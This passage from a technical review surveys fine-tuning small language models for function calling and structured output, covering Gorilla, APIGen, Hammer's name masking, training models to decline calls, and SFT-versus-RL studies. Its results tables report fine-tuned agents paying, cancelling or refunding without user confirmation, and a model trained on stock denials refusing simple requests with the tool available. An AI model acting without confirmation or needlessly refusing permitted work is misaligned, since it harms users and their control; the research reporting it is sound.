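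The table may also overstate how often the prompted models invented calls. The researchers left 175 poorly documented TensorFlow models out of their database, so a correct call to one of those would have counted as invented.

The version in the last row trained with the correct documentation page in every prompt. On the third collection, Hugging Face, it got 91% of calls right when the test prompt included the correct page, compared with 46% for the version trained without documentation. With no page, it got no calls right on any of the three collections. When a keyword search chose the page, only 17% of its Hugging Face calls were correct and 77% were real but wrong. It had apparently learned to copy whatever page it received, much as ServiceNow's early model came to depend on suggested names.

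Copying is useful when the documentation changes. In one example, where the user wants to remove the background from a picture, Patil and colleagues changed the model name in the documentation from `fcn_resnet50` to `fcn_resnet101`, and Gorilla changed its call to match. It did the same when the repository changed. They don't report how often Gorilla adapts to such changes, and a prompted model might have followed the edited documentation equally well.

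### APIGen's three checks

If the prompt will supply the definitions, a model mainly needs practice in reading them, preferably with many different functions. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, built a large training set for this at Salesforce, using 3,673 functions that software could actually run. Most were web services. A language model received the descriptions of one or more functions, together with some example pairs, and wrote new requests with matching calls. Each pair then had to pass three checks:

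1. Format: the call must parse as JSON and use only functions and arguments that appear in the definitions.
2. Execution: software runs the call and discards the pair if it fails.
3. Meaning: a second language model compares the request, the call and the result, and rejects the pair if they don't match.

The researchers had four models write about 40,000 pairs each.

| Model that wrote the pairs | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed meaning | Kept |
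|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 |

Execution caught more faulty pairs than any other check, but the last check rejected about one in five of the pairs that ran without an error. The checks also missed some errors. Three people inspected 600 of the released pairs and found small faults, such as a wrong argument value, in 28 of them.

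Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two DeepSeek-Coder models on the verified pairs to produce xLAM-1B and xLAM-7B. They tested both on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the standard benchmark, which covers choosing functions, filling in arguments and declining to make a call when no function fits. In June 2024, xLAM-7B scored 85.7%, about the same as a prompted GPT-4 Turbo (85.6%). Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 40.4%. Returning the pairs that had failed the second and third checks to the training data lowered the scores, especially for the smaller model.

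This was a favourable test for xLAM, because the researchers had modelled their types of request on BFCL's.

### Reliance on names

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Hammer* that xLAM-7B beat IBM's Granite-20B on BFCL but did far worse on NexusRaven, a benchmark with a different set of functions. Its F1 for choosing the right function on NexusRaven was 54, compared with 87 for Qwen2-7B, a general chat model with no extra training. Fine-tuning had still helped, since a DeepSeek-Coder model without it scored 27.

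Lin and colleagues attribute much of the unevenness to names. If `fetch_data` reads from a database in the training pairs but calls an outside service in the test, a model that relies on the name may choose it wrongly. Parameter names can mislead in the same way, for instance if `timeout` was a number of seconds in training but must be text such as "10s" in the test.

To test this, they replaced the function and parameter names in another benchmark, Seal-Tools, with random strings. The descriptions still contained everything a model needed, but xLAM-1B's score dropped sharply.

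Function masking replaces function names with meaningless strings during training. `TodaysForecast` might become `x7Kq2` in both the prompt and the correct call. The new name gives no clue to what the function does, so the model has to read the description. *One Task, Many Interfaces*, an October 2026 study that trains models to behave consistently when a tool's interface changes, relabels two BFCL functions as `function_01` and `function_02`. Only their descriptions show which one returns a religion's beliefs and which returns its founder.

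The table compares a DeepSeek-Coder model before fine-tuning with xLAM-7B and a version trained with the Hammer method. The scores are F1 for functions and arguments together.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | xLAM-7B | Hammer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, level 1 | 56.7 | 80.7 | 75.2 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 39.6 | 64.2 | 60.0 |
| Tool-Alpaca | 20.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Seal-Tools | 65.5 | 76.9 | 93.2 |
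| NexusRaven | 46.5 | 57.5 | 83.4 |

Both fine-tuned models trained on APIGen's pairs but on different examples of declining, so masking may not explain the whole difference. In a separate experiment that varied only the share of masked examples, more masking slowed learning on the benchmark that supplied the training data but improved results on another.

When the researchers started from the stronger Qwen2-7B, average F1 for choosing functions rose only from 85.9 to 89.7. F1 with arguments included rose from 59.8 to 76.2, close to the 78.8 of a prompted GPT-4 from 2023. The general model could already choose functions fairly well, so most of the gain came from filling in arguments more accurately.

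Performance can also change when users rephrase a request or when the tool list includes related tools, according to work by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor cited in *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026). *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that changing "write" to "discuss" in a coding request often made a model answer in text instead of calling a tool. The two verbs mean different things, so some of this change is appropriate.

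Adding unrelated tools may do little harm to a fine-tuned model's performance. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, to act as an office assistant. It averaged about 99% success on the kinds of task it was trained on, even after they added six tools from other fields.

### Calling a function when none applies

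If every training output is a function call, the correct first token always opens a call. Training then makes every other first token less likely, including the first word of "None of these functions can do that", as in the earlier calculation with three weather functions. The model can reduce its loss without learning to detect when no function fits, because the training data contains no such cases.

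*HobbyLM* (2026) shows the result in a model with only 500 million parameters. After training on single calls, the model declined only 15.3% of the BFCL requests that no listed function could satisfy. Its developers then made multi-turn conversations 21% of the training data. This raised the share of those requests it declined to 90.7%, but its accuracy on simple calls fell from 22.7% to 0.7%. They settled for forcing a call whenever the prompt contains tools. They also tried constrained decoding, and the remaining errors were wrongly formatted values and calls to real but unsuitable tools.

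Larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. The office assistant's training data combined examples of office tasks with public collections of tool use, from which Kovalenko and Redchych had removed most of the refusals. After fine-tuning, the share of BFCL's unsuitable requests that Qwen3-4B correctly declined fell from 88.8% to 75.0%. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 81.2% to 35.4%.

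Fine-tuning also made Qwen3-4B more likely to act on things that didn't exist. When asked to reply to someone who had never written, the original model handled 74.5% of cases correctly and the fine-tuned model 19.1%. When two contacts shared a first name, neither version ever asked which one the user meant.

### Teaching a model to decline

Fine-tuning data can include examples that teach a model to decline when none of the available functions fits the request. Lin and colleagues made 7,500 of these from existing prompt-target pairs by removing the correct function from the prompt and changing the target to an empty list. With more such examples, Qwen2-1.5B declined more reliably but called functions less accurately. The best balance came when the examples made up about 10% of the data, though the researchers warn that this share may differ for other models.

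The kind of example matters as well as the number. Kovalenko and Redchych first trained Qwen3-4B without filtering the public data, and about 780 of the sampled conversations contained stock phrases denying access to a tool. The model then answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling a tool. In 255 of those answers, it reproduced these denials even though the tool was in its prompt.

They then tried two kinds of decline example. In one, they removed the tool that an office task required. In the other, they paired a public request only with tools on a similar topic that couldn't satisfy it. The last two columns come from an online shop whose tools never appeared in training.

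| Training data | Correct calls, BFCL | Correctly declined, BFCL | Success with shopping tools | Payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.0% | 88.8% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Public refusals kept | 31.4% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 37 |
| Most refusals removed | 84.8% | 75.0% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Needed office tool missing | 87.0% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 42 |
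| Similar but unsuitable tools | 86.7% | 89.6% | 73.9% | 64 |

Removing an office tool didn't change how often the model declined in this part of BFCL, where the offered functions don't match the request. The examples with similar tools restored the original rate. However, they came from requests that the original Qwen3-4B had already declined, and used its own answers as the targets, so they may have preserved an existing ability. It's unclear whether they would help a model that had never learned to decline.

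With that recipe, the model also paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 64 times in 547 shopping tasks, and its overall success fell back to the original level. The recipe with a missing tool caused a different problem in another model, Falcon3-3B, which almost stopped calling the shopping tools. A benchmark score for how well a model declines doesn't measure either problem.

### Learning from wrong answers

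Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that supervised fine-tuning gives no explicit signal about which tokens to avoid. Preference training provides one by pairing a good answer with a bad one and making the good one relatively more likely.

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) compared the two methods. Their benchmark distinguishes between calling a tool, asking for missing information, saying that the tools can't help, and answering directly. A direct answer is always a hallucination, because every question needs a tool. To make declining harder than in BFCL, they had a language model write questions closely related to the offered tool but beyond what it could do. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model.

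| Training | Called a tool when none was listed | Correct calls, BFCL | Correctly declined, BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-calling data | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| Declines and follow-up questions added | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Preference training on such examples | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Preference training made models better at declining to call a tool without reducing how often they made correct calls. However, the training data also contained a larger share of calls, including pairs that contrasted a correct call with a damaged version of it. These examples may have protected accuracy as much as the training method did.

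Kovalenko and Redchych got the opposite result. After preference training, their model correctly declined 69.2% of requests, compared with 77.5% after the same amount of further supervised training. But in the largest group of their preference pairs, they labeled a call as good and a refusal as bad, so the model had learned to prefer calls. Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of examples matters more than the training method.

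### Comparisons with larger prompted models

Ross and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo classify the models' free-form answers to 300 questions. The best 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 66.1, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo (64.6) and GPT-4o (61.3). The small model had an advantage because the same procedure produced its training data and the test. On BFCL's ordinary calls, GPT-4o scored 79.8%, well ahead of the small model's 62.5%.

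Small general models have since improved so much that fine-tuning adds little on single calls. Qwen3-4B got 88.0% of BFCL's standard calls right without further training, and none of Kovalenko and Redchych's fine-tuned versions beat that. On longer conversations, their main version raised accuracy from 21.9% to 26.6%, which is still low. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) also warns that a model can score near the maximum on single calls and still fail at conversations.

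Some large gains on this benchmark come partly from better formatting. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 0% on making calls and 100% on declining to make them, because BFCL's software couldn't parse its calls and treated every unreadable answer as a refusal. With a more tolerant parser, it got 24.7% of the standard calls right. Fine-tuning raised the official score to 74.5%, so about a third of the apparent gain came from using the expected format.

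Frontier models also call tools that don't fit the request. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models correctly declined 80.2% of BFCL's unsuitable requests on average, and that the error rate among open models reached 37.5%. The best fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored higher, at 89.6%, but on a separate test, and the unmodified Qwen3-4B did almost as well. None of these studies compares a fine-tuned small model with a frontier model from late 2026 on the same unfamiliar tools.

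## Controlled tests on new rules and new combinations

Few people can search all of a model's pretraining data, so it is hard to be sure that a tool or database is new to the model. Artificial tasks largely avoid this problem. Researchers make up a small language and generate every pair from its rules, so they know exactly which words, combinations and rules the training pairs contained. In these tests, fine-tuned models often fail on new combinations of familiar parts, and they may keep applying an old rule when the prompt contains a new one. More varied training prompts fix some of these failures, and worked reasoning in the training outputs fixes others.

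### SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a task called SCAN, in which a model translates simple commands into sequences of actions. One of their tests works like this:

```
Training:   walk        ->  WALK
            walk twice  ->  WALK WALK
            jump        ->  JUMP
Test:       jump twice  ->  JUMP JUMP
```

The training data contains "jump" and "twice" but never the two together, though a person would have no trouble with the test command "jump twice". The researchers trained small neural networks without pretraining. When they split the commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When the training data contained "jump" only on its own, the best network got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right.

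The networks did much better with "turn left", reaching about 90% under the same restriction. The action for turning left also occurs in the outputs for commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it as part of longer sequences, whereas they had seen `JUMP` only as a complete output. Adding eight different combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the rest to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

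*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) used sentences closer to ordinary English. Models translated them into logical formulas that state who did what to whom. In the training data, "hedgehog" might appear only as the subject of a sentence ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), while the test used it as the object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Models trained from scratch scored 96–99% on familiar combinations and 16–35% on new ones. Scores on the new combinations varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so small differences between single runs mean little.

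Some new combinations are harder than others. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that a case like the hedgehog only requires a model to put a different word into a fixed template. Other COGS tests require a new structure. For instance, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in the training data but modify subjects in the test. In a workflow, the easier case would be a new function in a familiar position, and the harder one would be a loop inside a condition when the training pairs contain loops and conditions only separately.

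*ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the formulas' notation strongly affect COGS scores. This makes COGS a less reliable test of whether a model understands a sentence. The problem matters less for structured output, where writing the notation correctly is part of the task.

### Fine-tuning and prompting at different sizes

Pretrained models do much better on these tests, but making them larger doesn't reliably help. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of adapting Google's T5 and PaLM models. Ordinary fine-tuning updates all the weights. Prompt tuning freezes the model and trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before each input. The third method puts a few dozen retrieved examples in the prompt and trains nothing.

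The table shows the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the correct one. The geography questions come from people asking about rivers, states and cities. The calendar requests in the last row also need information from an organisation chart, as in "create an event with my manager". Only 16 of about 21,000 training pairs were of this kind.

| Test | T5, 60 million parameters, fine-tuned | T5, 11 billion, fine-tuned | T5, 11 billion, prompt tuning | PaLM, 540 billion, examples in prompt |
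|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, familiar combinations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.1 |
| COGS, new combinations | 88.7 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 58.8 |
| Geography, familiar | 91.1 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 86.8 |
| Geography, new (average of three tests) | 68.3 | 67.6 | 81.2 | 63.6 |
| Calendar only | 78.9 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 60.0 |
| Calendar and organisation chart | 37.8 | 33.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

A fine-tuned model with 60 million parameters beat a prompted model with 540 billion in every row of the table. But a fine-tuned T5 model nearly 200 times larger than the 60-million-parameter one did almost no better on new combinations. Larger fine-tuned models did clearly better on only one of the study's four datasets, a set of database questions that isn't in the table. Prompt tuning helped the largest T5 model with the new geography questions but did badly on the mixed calendar requests.

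Many of the wrong outputs were still valid. When asked "what river flows through" a certain place, the largest T5 model wrote a query for rivers located in that place. In the training outputs, the word for "river" came before the location function 51 times and before the correct function, `traverse_2`, only four times. In 72% of its errors on that set of questions, the model replaced a three-token sequence with one that was more common in the training data.

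Larger models made fewer syntax errors, but fine-tuning seems to have made them rely more on familiar patterns. For the request "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", the smallest T5 model correctly looked up the team's members as attendees. The largest instead titled the event "Team Meeting", an error that a parser would not catch.

The prompted model did poorly partly because of how the search chose its examples. For "Schedule a meeting with my manager", the closest training request is "Schedule a meeting with Alex", which doesn't show how to look up a manager. "Who is my manager" looks less similar but would be more useful. When Qiu and colleagues let the search compare examples with the correct output, which a real system can't do, PaLM's score on the mixed calendar requests rose from 5.0% to 36.7%, slightly above the largest fine-tuned T5. The prompts also had room for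 fewer than 2,000 tokens of examples. Current models accept far more, so these results are weak evidence of how prompting compares with fine-tuning today.

### A card game with a changed rule

Tests on new combinations keep a task's rules the same. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) also changed a rule in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where "SFT" means supervised fine-tuning and "RL" means reinforcement learning.

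In the card game, a model receives four cards and must combine their values, using each once, to make 24. It writes its answer as JSON, with the cards, their values and a formula. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule.

Suppose the cards are an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. Under the training rule the king is worth 10, and 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 is a correct answer. Under the new rule the king is worth 13, and a correct answer is (13 − 6 + 1) × 3. A model that still writes the first formula produces valid JSON and correct arithmetic but doesn't follow the new rule.

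The researchers first fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model until it could write answers in the right format. They then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. They repeated the procedure on a navigation task, in which the model trained on compass directions and then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right".

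| Test with the changed rule | Starting point | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, hands solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning left the model almost unable to navigate under the new rule. The title's claim that reinforcement learning generalises is less convincing for the card game, where the model still failed on 85% of hands even with up to five attempts at each. The new rule also required arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appeared in the training hands, so a failure could mean that the model ignored the rule or that it couldn't do the sums.

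Reinforcement learning also depended on the supervised training before it. When Chu and colleagues skipped that stage, every run failed because the original model wrote long, rambling answers from which the scoring program couldn't extract a formula. Too much supervised training was also a problem, since reinforcement learning couldn't restore accuracy under the new rule when it started from a heavily overfitted navigation model.

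### When the damage happens

The comparison depends on when supervised training stops. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game and tested the model at many points during training. The model learned the output format first. Accuracy under the changed rule then peaked early and declined, while accuracy under the familiar rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the lost accuracy under the changed rule but rarely raised it above its early peak.

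Jin and colleagues think part of the explanation is that many hands have several correct formulas. Each training pair contains only one, so supervised fine-tuning treats the others as errors, while reinforcement learning rewards any formula that works. The same could happen with SQL queries and workflows, which often have several correct versions.

Stopping training early would avoid much of this damage, but the usual warning sign, rising loss on held-out examples, is missing. That loss kept falling for the familiar rule while the model got worse at the new one. A developer would notice the decline only by testing some inputs with a deliberately changed rule.

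More training isn't always harmful, however. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), fine-tuning on outputs with long worked reasoning first lowered performance on other kinds of task, but with more training, performance recovered and eventually passed the original model's. A short run would therefore have made fine-tuning look worse than it was. The result also depended on the quality of the data and the original model's capability.

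### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the training prompts caused much of the failure. Every prompt in the card game had stated the same rule, so a model could reduce its loss without using the sentence that stated it. Training therefore did not push the model to base its answers on that sentence.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a card game with face cards worth 10, then told it they were worth 5. Under the new rule, it solved none of the hands. When they scored its answers as if face cards were still worth 10, it solved 68%, close to its 71% on ordinary hands. The model could still play the game but was ignoring the new instruction.

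The researchers then varied the rule during training. For example, some prompts made all the face cards worth 8 or 9, others made them worth 7, 8 and 9, and the correct answers changed to match. They also tried training outputs that worked through the problem before giving the answer. The table shows the percentage of hands that Llama solved.

| Training method | Familiar rule (all worth 10) | New rule (all worth 5) | New rule (worth 11, 12 and 13) |
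|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 |
| Worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 |

Varied prompts largely solved the problem when the new values were small, but they barely helped with the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, which needs larger numbers. Varying the prompts encouraged the model to use the stated rule, but it still couldn't do the unfamiliar arithmetic. Performance on that rule improved substantially only with worked reasoning.

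These results contradict Chu and colleagues' conclusion that supervised fine-tuning itself causes the failure. Chu and colleagues drew that conclusion partly because more varied training data hadn't helped, but that data added failed attempts and feedback while keeping the same rule.

The best results still involved reinforcement learning, because the worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained that way on the same game. They kept only its correct answers. For each model, they reported the saved version with the best average score across the tests, including the tests with new rules. A developer who doesn't know the future rules can't choose a model this way, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

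A second game, Sokoban, is closer to function calling. The player pushes boxes around a grid with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". After training on those words, models scored zero when the prompt replaced them with numbers, letters or symbols. The researchers then gave each training example four random words for the commands and defined them in the prompt. Success with new command names rose to between 84% and 92%. This training method closely resembles replacing function names with meaningless strings, which helped models choose unfamiliar tools. Training with random command words didn't make models better at harder puzzles, and they did somewhat worse on a larger grid.

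The amount of data may matter too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning typically uses several attempts at each question, while supervised fine-tuning often uses one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, more than supervised fine-tuning with one answer per question did. When they increased the supervised data to match the total number of attempts, about 138,000, the two methods did about equally well. Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of that data came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger general model.

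About 98,000 of those 138,000 attempts ended in a wrong answer, yet including them helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that they contained useful intermediate steps. A function call or a short query has no such steps, so this result doesn't justify training on wrong calls. The study also tested whether skills carry over from mathematics to other subjects, which is a different question from whether a model follows a changed rule.

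### Putting the training data in the prompt

Prompting and fine-tuning can produce different results from the same information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a set of invented facts or putting the facts in its prompt.

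In one test, the training sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, such as "Daphne Barrington" followed by "the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The model then had to give the name when shown the description. With all the training sentences in its prompt, it got nearly every answer right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right and tended to choose names that had come at the end of other training sentences.

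This is a risk when training a model on documentation for structured output. A model that learns "`TodaysForecast` returns the weather for today" may not produce that name when a user asks for today's weather. Pairs of requests and correct calls avoid the problem because they train the model to go from the request to the call, as it must in use.

The prompted model also did better at drawing conclusions from two facts, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". However, its advantage shrank when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. On some tests, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Neither method did well when the training data contained only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

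Lampinen and colleagues used prompting to improve the fine-tuning data. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole training set along with one document at a time, and asked what followed from the document in light of the rest. Fine-tuning with these additions worked much better than fine-tuning on the original data alone, and often better than putting the data in the prompt. To teach function names, a developer could similarly have a model turn each page of documentation into many requests with matching calls, then check the calls before training.

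A smaller experiment is closer to writing code. The model had to transform mathematical expressions by invented rules that resemble calculus. For example, sin(x) becomes meep(x), and 35ˣ becomes x³⁵. A product u × v becomes v × u plus the product of the two transformed parts. The correct output for 35ˣ × sin(x) is therefore:

sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x)

The test problems multiplied types of expression that the training examples had never multiplied together. The model did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones, perhaps because every expression had the same structure and only the parts changed. With only a few examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew. The scoring measured overlap with the correct text, so an expression with a mistake could still get most of the credit.

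With eight training examples, fine-tuning worked better when each training output began with a sentence identifying the types of expression involved. Putting that sentence after the answer didn't help. Sentences written by a language model didn't help either, although the researchers hadn't refined the prompt that produced them.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Qiu and colleagues, whose small fine-tuned models beat a much larger prompted one, because the two studies put different shares of their training data in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned on hundreds or thousands of pairs but could fit only a few dozen in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues put all or much of the training data in the prompt, and their expression test had very few examples to begin with. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a third pattern with made-up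 formal languages. Fine-tuning did better on test strings like those in training, and the two methods did equally well on strings unlike those in training.

### From artificial tasks to real systems

The card game suggests that if every training prompt contains the same instructions, a fine-tuned workflow or query model may learn to ignore them. If a company later adds the instruction "every schedule must declare a time zone", the model's output may not change.

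Varying the instructions, and changing the correct outputs to match, should reduce this risk. There is some evidence for this from real tasks, where training on varied database schemas helped models write SQL for rearranged databases. But the benefit can be narrow. In the card game, practice with different card values didn't prepare the model for larger numbers. Similarly, a model trained with different function names may still not be ready for a new rule about how functions fit together.

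A developer could easily copy Lin and colleagues' double scoring by changing a rule in the prompt and checking the outputs against both the old and new rules. If most outputs follow the old rule, the model isn't responding to the instruction and needs more varied training prompts. If most follow neither rule, the model probably lacks the ability to do the task, and better instructions alone are unlikely to help.

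The artificial tests are less informative about invented names. SCAN has only six actions, and the card game has no function names to remember. None of these studies measures how often a model makes up a name. Qiu and colleagues left out SQL because writing it requires reading a database schema. The studies also don't combine fine-tuning with retrieved definitions, the combination that helped ServiceNow's model handle unfamiliar steps.

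SCAN and COGS may also make new combinations look harder than they usually are in practice, because their training data contains no examples of the combinations being tested. Real usage logs often contain a few, which can help a great deal. On Qiu and colleagues' mixed calendar requests, the largest fine-tuned T5 model scored 11.4% with eight examples of the combination in its training data and 59.2% with 32. A developer who knows which combinations are rare could write a few dozen pairs for them.

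None of these studies tests a leading model from late 2026. Such models usually reason before they answer, and worked reasoning was the most effective remedy in the card game, so they may follow new rules much more reliably. A small fine-tuned model could learn to reason too, but it would then write many more tokens before each answer and lose some of the speed that made fine-tuning attractive to Microsoft.

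## How much checking the training pairs matters

The worked reasoning that helped so much in the card game contained only correct answers, and developers had filtered many of the other training sets too. The gains from such data may come from the correctness of the outputs, or simply from training on many examples in the right format. Studies of SQL and tool calls suggest that both contribute. Checked pairs usually train a better model than the same number of unchecked ones, but unchecked pairs can provide most of the gain, and filtering can remove examples that would have helped the model.

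### What a filter removes

Take 1,000 raw pairs, of which 20% are wrong. A check that catches 90% of the wrong pairs and rejects 5% of the good ones keeps 20 wrong pairs and 760 good ones, so 2.6% of the remaining pairs are wrong. A check that only parses the output might catch 30% of the wrong pairs. If it also rejects 5% of the good ones, it keeps 140 wrong pairs and 760 good ones, and about 16% are still wrong. In general,

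share wrong after checking = w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − r)]

where w is the share of raw pairs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong pairs that the check catches, and r is the share of good pairs that it rejects.

The formula doesn't account for which pairs the check removes. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 requests were hard, and a language model wrote the outputs, getting 160 of the hard ones and 40 of the easy ones wrong. The error rate is again 20%, but even a perfect check would leave 40 hard pairs and 760 easy ones, cutting the share of hard requests from 20% to 5%.

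Losing the hard pairs matters because a pair mostly helps with inputs that resemble it. In *Know Your Context Bank*, Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google with 1,501 cleaned pairs of questions and SQL queries. They wrote test questions whose queries varied in how much logic they shared with the nearest pair. The table shows how many points of accuracy the pairs added. The fine-tuned model is compared with the same model trained on equally many pairs from other databases, and Gemini is compared with Gemini prompted without examples.

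| New logic in the test query | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on the pairs | Gemini 3.8 Flash, three pairs retrieved into the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (reworded question) | +38.0 | +22.2 |
| About a quarter | +15.5 | +12.0 |
| About half | +9.0 | +10.5 |
| About three quarters | +1.0 | +3.0 |

If a filter removes every pair with a certain query structure, the remaining pairs are a poor substitute for them in both training and prompting.

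Quantity and variety also help in their own right. *OmniSQL* (2025) reports that accuracy rose as a model was trained on growing shares of a large synthetic SQL dataset. *Text2SQL-Flow* (2025) found that, with the number of pairs fixed at 2,400, accuracy fell whenever one of the methods of varying the queries or one of the question styles was left out. A strict filter therefore has to improve the data enough to make up for the pairs it discards.

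### Training on wrong code and wrong reasoning

In a large experiment on competitive programming, filtering the training data did harm. For *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write solutions to contest problems and ran each one against tests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on three versions of the data.

| Training solutions | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
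|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Only those that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Only those that failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

The first row has about three times as much data as the others, so its lead over the second may come from quantity. The other two rows are equal in size, and the wrong solutions did better by five points on one benchmark and by almost nothing on the other. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions belonged to harder problems, so the difficulty of the problems can outweigh the correctness of the solutions. Testing whether wrong solutions are harmless would require comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problems.

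Results in mathematics are similar. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 worked solutions. The original model averaged 56.7 across four benchmarks. That average rose to 66.3 after training on solutions with correct answers, and to 63.1 after training on the same number with wrong answers. Most of the 3.2-point difference comes from three questions on a 30-question exam.

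Li, Cao and colleagues also corrupted the correct solutions on purpose. The trained model still scored 62.0 when 70% of the digits were replaced at random, but only 2.7 when all of them were. Shuffling the reasoning steps left the score at 56.1, about its score before training, and deleting the steps to leave only the final write-up lowered it to 49.5. They conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its content, although the drop to 2.7 shows that some of the content must be correct.

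Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been right, because the researchers identified them by exact matching, which rejects a correct answer written in a different form. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang rechecked another mathematics dataset and found that at least 16% of the answers labelled incorrect were correct. An earlier study had used that dataset to argue that reinforcement learning works almost as well with wrong answers as with right ones. After Zhu and Kang removed the mislabelled answers, the model trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on the main benchmark than the one trained on right answers.

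These results probably carry over poorly to names and schemas, because a function call or a short query has no sound intermediate steps to learn from. If the output contains an invented name such as `DailyForecast`, training on it directly makes the model more likely to produce that name, and nothing else in the pair offsets this.

The distribution of errors may matter as much as their number. Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. If one in ten pairs for a common request contains a random mistake, the correct name still has a probability of about 90%, and a system that always picks the most probable token will nearly always write it. But if the people who wrote the data made the same mistake every time a certain situation arose, that mistake becomes the most probable output in that situation.

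### Wrong reference queries in BIRD

The human-written pairs in the SQL benchmark BIRD contain many mistakes of this kind. In *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues, 2024), an audit of 106 banking questions found problems in 49% of the pairs and a wrong reference query in 21%. A later audit, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in the question, the accompanying notes or the query in 263 of 498 development examples (53%). For *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), experts examined about 2,500 training pairs and corrected something in 61% of them and the query itself in 52%.

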